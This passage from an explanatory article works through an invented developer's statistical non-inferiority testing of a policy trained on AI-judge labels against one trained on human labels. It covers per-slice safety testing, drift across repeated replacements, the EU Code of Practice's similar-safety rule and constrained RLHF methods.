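of the time. For an 80% chance of passing them all, each test needs a power of $0.8^{1/10}$, or about 98%. By the usual formula, this raises the number of responses in a high-stakes slice from 12,400 to 26,700 per model. The exact test needs about 60,000, which comes to 300,000 per model for the five high-stakes slices.

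If an AI judge screened these answers and flagged 1% of the safe ones from both policies, people would have about 6,000 false alarms to check.

### Making the test smaller

Using fewer slices lowers the power each test needs. With four slices, each test needs about 95% power instead of 98%, and even at 80% power a policy that is equally safe everywhere would pass all four tests 41% of the time. The developer should choose the slices by how severe a failure would be, before seeing the results. It can still report the other slices without letting them block the release, but there is a risk that nobody may look closely at slices that don't affect the decision.

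Pooling related slices also saves responses, but it weakens the margin. If the developer combines $k$ slices of equal size with the same old failure rate, and only one gets worse, the rate in that slice can rise almost $(k+1)$-fold before the pooled rate doubles. That is nearly threefold for two slices and nearly sixfold for all five high-stakes slices. Pooling therefore makes sense only where the developer expects the same kind of mistake across the slices, as with two groups of drugs that have similar dosing rules.

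Staged testing has fewer drawbacks. The developer could start with 5,000 responses per slice and reject the new policy if it fails 12 or more times. A policy with a failure rate of 0.1% would be rejected at this stage about 0.5% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.4% about 98% of the time. Stopping early to reject a policy does not increase the risk of approving a bad one, but stopping early to approve it does, unless the developer sets a stricter threshold for the early test. Since one failed slice blocks the release, it also makes sense to begin with the slices where the two kinds of label disagreed most.

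### Repeated replacements

The developer will probably change its training signal again, for example when a better AI judge becomes available. If it compares each new policy only with the previous one, small losses can add up. Suppose five replacements each raise the rate of dangerous doses by 30%. With 60,000 responses per model, the first replacement has roughly a three in four chance of passing the test. Later ones are more likely to pass because dangerous doses become more common, which lets the test measure the 30% rise more precisely. After all five, the rate is $1.3^5 \approx 3.7$ times the original.

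Medical researchers call this problem bio-creep. *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (Everson-Stewart and Emerson, 2010) describes how a series of slightly worse treatments could lead researchers to accept an ineffective or harmful one. In the paper's simulations, this was rare unless the effect of the comparison treatment changed from one trial to the next. That exception matters for AI developers because a model's failure rate can change when users start asking different questions. The risk of drift may also be greater if developers choose each new signal mainly because it is cheaper.

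The remedy is to compare every new policy with the same reference, in this case the original policy trained on human labels. After two replacements that each raise the failure rate by 30%, the policy fails 1.69 times as often as the reference and has about a 25% chance of passing the test. After three, it fails 2.2 times as often and has about a 1% chance of passing.

The developer has to keep the original model and run it again on the new prompts with the current judge, because old scores may no longer be comparable. Drug researchers rarely have this option, and Olivas-Martinez and colleagues identify the lack of a placebo group as a key difficulty in non-inferiority trials. A fixed reference still has to be good enough to begin with, and the developer should replace it if standards rise.

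### The similar-safety rule in the EU code

The safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) also allows comparisons between the most advanced AI models and a reference model. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

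A company can use one of its models as a "safe reference model" for a particular risk if the model was on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025, or if it has been through the full risk assessment and the company found its risks acceptable. The company must also know the model well and have no other reason to think that its risks are unacceptable. It can then treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" if three conditions hold:

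1. The company does not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on all relevant lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard small increases in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
3. The company knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially, and has no other reason to think the risk has grown.

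The company has to justify all this in its report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. It must also leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and gaps in its knowledge of the reference model. In return, it can skip some duties for that risk, including independent external evaluations. If the new model qualifies for every risk the company has identified, the company also doesn't have to update its report every six months.

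*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, calls the rule broad. It gives the example of a company that trains three models at once, shows that the largest is safe, and applies similar safeguards to a smaller one. The rule seems reasonable there, because a smaller model is usually less capable of causing serious harm.

The rule works less well for a change of training signal. A new signal may change how a model behaves without changing its capabilities, so the benchmark condition could reveal little. The third condition covers behaviour, but only differences the company knows about. A company that has run few tests will know of few differences, whereas an undersized study is unlikely to pass a non-inferiority test. The code also sets no number for a "negligible" margin.

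It is unclear whether a model that qualifies as similarly safe can become the next reference. The requirement for a full assessment should make long chains of small changes harder. If a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped.

Our invented developer could not rely on this rule for most of its slices anyway, because the chapter deals with large-scale risks. It names four that every company must assess: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A company may also have to consider risks to public mental health, but checking for a dangerous dose for one patient is mainly left to the developer's own tests.

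### The results

The developer generates 60,000 responses from each policy in every high-stakes slice. The last column gives the upper limit from the exact test, which must be below 2.

| Slice | Old policy's failures | New policy's failures | Ratio | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medication doses | 61 | 112 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Medical emergencies | 58 | 63 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 64 | 51 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
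| Violence and weapons | 57 | 57 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Household chemicals and electricity | 59 | 55 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

The new policy passes in nine slices but fails on medication. The measured rate of dangerous answers there nearly doubled, but the data are compatible with a rise of up to 2.4 times. If medication questions make up 0.5% of traffic, the extra failures come to about four dangerous answers per million messages, far too few to affect the 50% win rate.

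Under its own rule, the developer cannot release the new policy. It should not widen the margin to 2.5 after seeing the result, even though the other nine slices look good.

### What to do about the failed slice

The simplest choice is to reject the replacement and keep the policy trained on human labels. This does not reduce safety, but the developer gives up the cheaper labels for every slice because of the result on one.

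The developer could instead keep human labels for medication and use AI labels for the rest. Suppose 1,000 of its 100,000 training pairs concern medication. If doctors charged \$10 per label, those pairs would cost \$10,000, compared with at least \$100,000 for ordinary human labels on everything. But training on one kind of prompt can affect behaviour on others, so human labels on medication questions may not fully restore the old behaviour there, and they may change behaviour elsewhere. The developer therefore has to retest all ten slices on new prompts. It also has to limit its attempts, because a policy just bad enough to fail has up to a 14% chance of passing at least one of three independent tests at the 5% level.

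Another option is to limit harm during training. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, train one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. The policy learns to be as helpful as possible, subject to

$$\text{mean harm} + K \times \text{standard deviation of harm} \le \tau$$

where $\tau$ is the limit and $K$ adds a safety margin for uncertainty. The researchers then test the policy on prompts they held back from training. If the upper confidence limit on its average harm is too high, the method returns "no solution found" instead of a policy. They prove that, under their statistical assumptions, the chance of returning an unsafe policy is no higher than a level the developer chooses.

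They set this level at 10% and ran the method 30 times on a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, and it never returned an unsafe policy. Thirty successes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9.5%, so the result only just supports the guarantee. Every policy also passed the final safety test, so these runs did not show the test rejecting an unsafe one. In a separate comparison on 100 prompts, GPT-4 judged a policy trained this way less harmful than one trained with an earlier method in 46% of cases and more harmful in 29%.

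The guarantee covers average harm, as scored by the harm model, on prompts like those in training. A few dangerous doses could go unnoticed in that average, just as they do in a win rate. The developer would have to apply the limit to medication questions separately, with a harm model that recognises dangerous doses.

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, limit the number of cases that get worse instead of the average. They start with a set of prompts $x_i$ and safe answers $y_i$, and compare how likely the new policy $\pi$ and a fixed reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are to give each answer:

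$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big\{\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i \mid x_i) - \log \pi(y_i \mid x_i) > \tau\big\} \le \alpha$$

In their main experiments, $\tau$ is 0.1 and $\alpha$ is 0.05, so at most 5% of the safe answers may become more than about 10% less likely. Training can't work directly with a yes-or-no count, so the researchers use a stricter approximation and adjust a training step only when it would break the limit.

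The method was tested under severe conditions, with harmful examples making up half of the training data. The table shows the results for Qwen 3.5 4B on two tasks. "Harmful answers" is the share of 700 harmful requests for which a classifier flagged the model's answer.

| Task and measure | Reference model | Ordinary training | Training with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging sentiment: accuracy | 94.0% | 97.3% | 95.7% |
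| Judging sentiment: harmful answers | 35.0% | 54.6% | 34.0% |
| School mathematics: accuracy | 17.0% | 63.3% | 26.7% |
| School mathematics: harmful answers | 35.0% | 63.7% | 36.0% |

The limit kept harm close to the reference level on both tasks, but on mathematics it also prevented most of the learning. It did not make the model safer than the reference, which already gave harmful answers to about a third of the requests. On the larger Qwen 3.5 9B, the method controlled the most harmful answers less well. After the sentiment task, a tenth of the answers had harm scores above 0.84, compared with 0.78 for the reference.

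The settings in these experiments are also much too loose for the invented case, where the rate of dangerous doses rose by less than 0.1 percentage points, so a policy could meet a 5% limit and still have this problem. Entesari and Fazlyab also measure the probability of stored safe answers, and suggest scoring the model's own answers in future work.

Neither method has a published result for failures as rare as one in 1,000, so the developer chooses human labels for medication. The developer keeps the old policy in service while training the new one, and will then compare the two on all ten slices.
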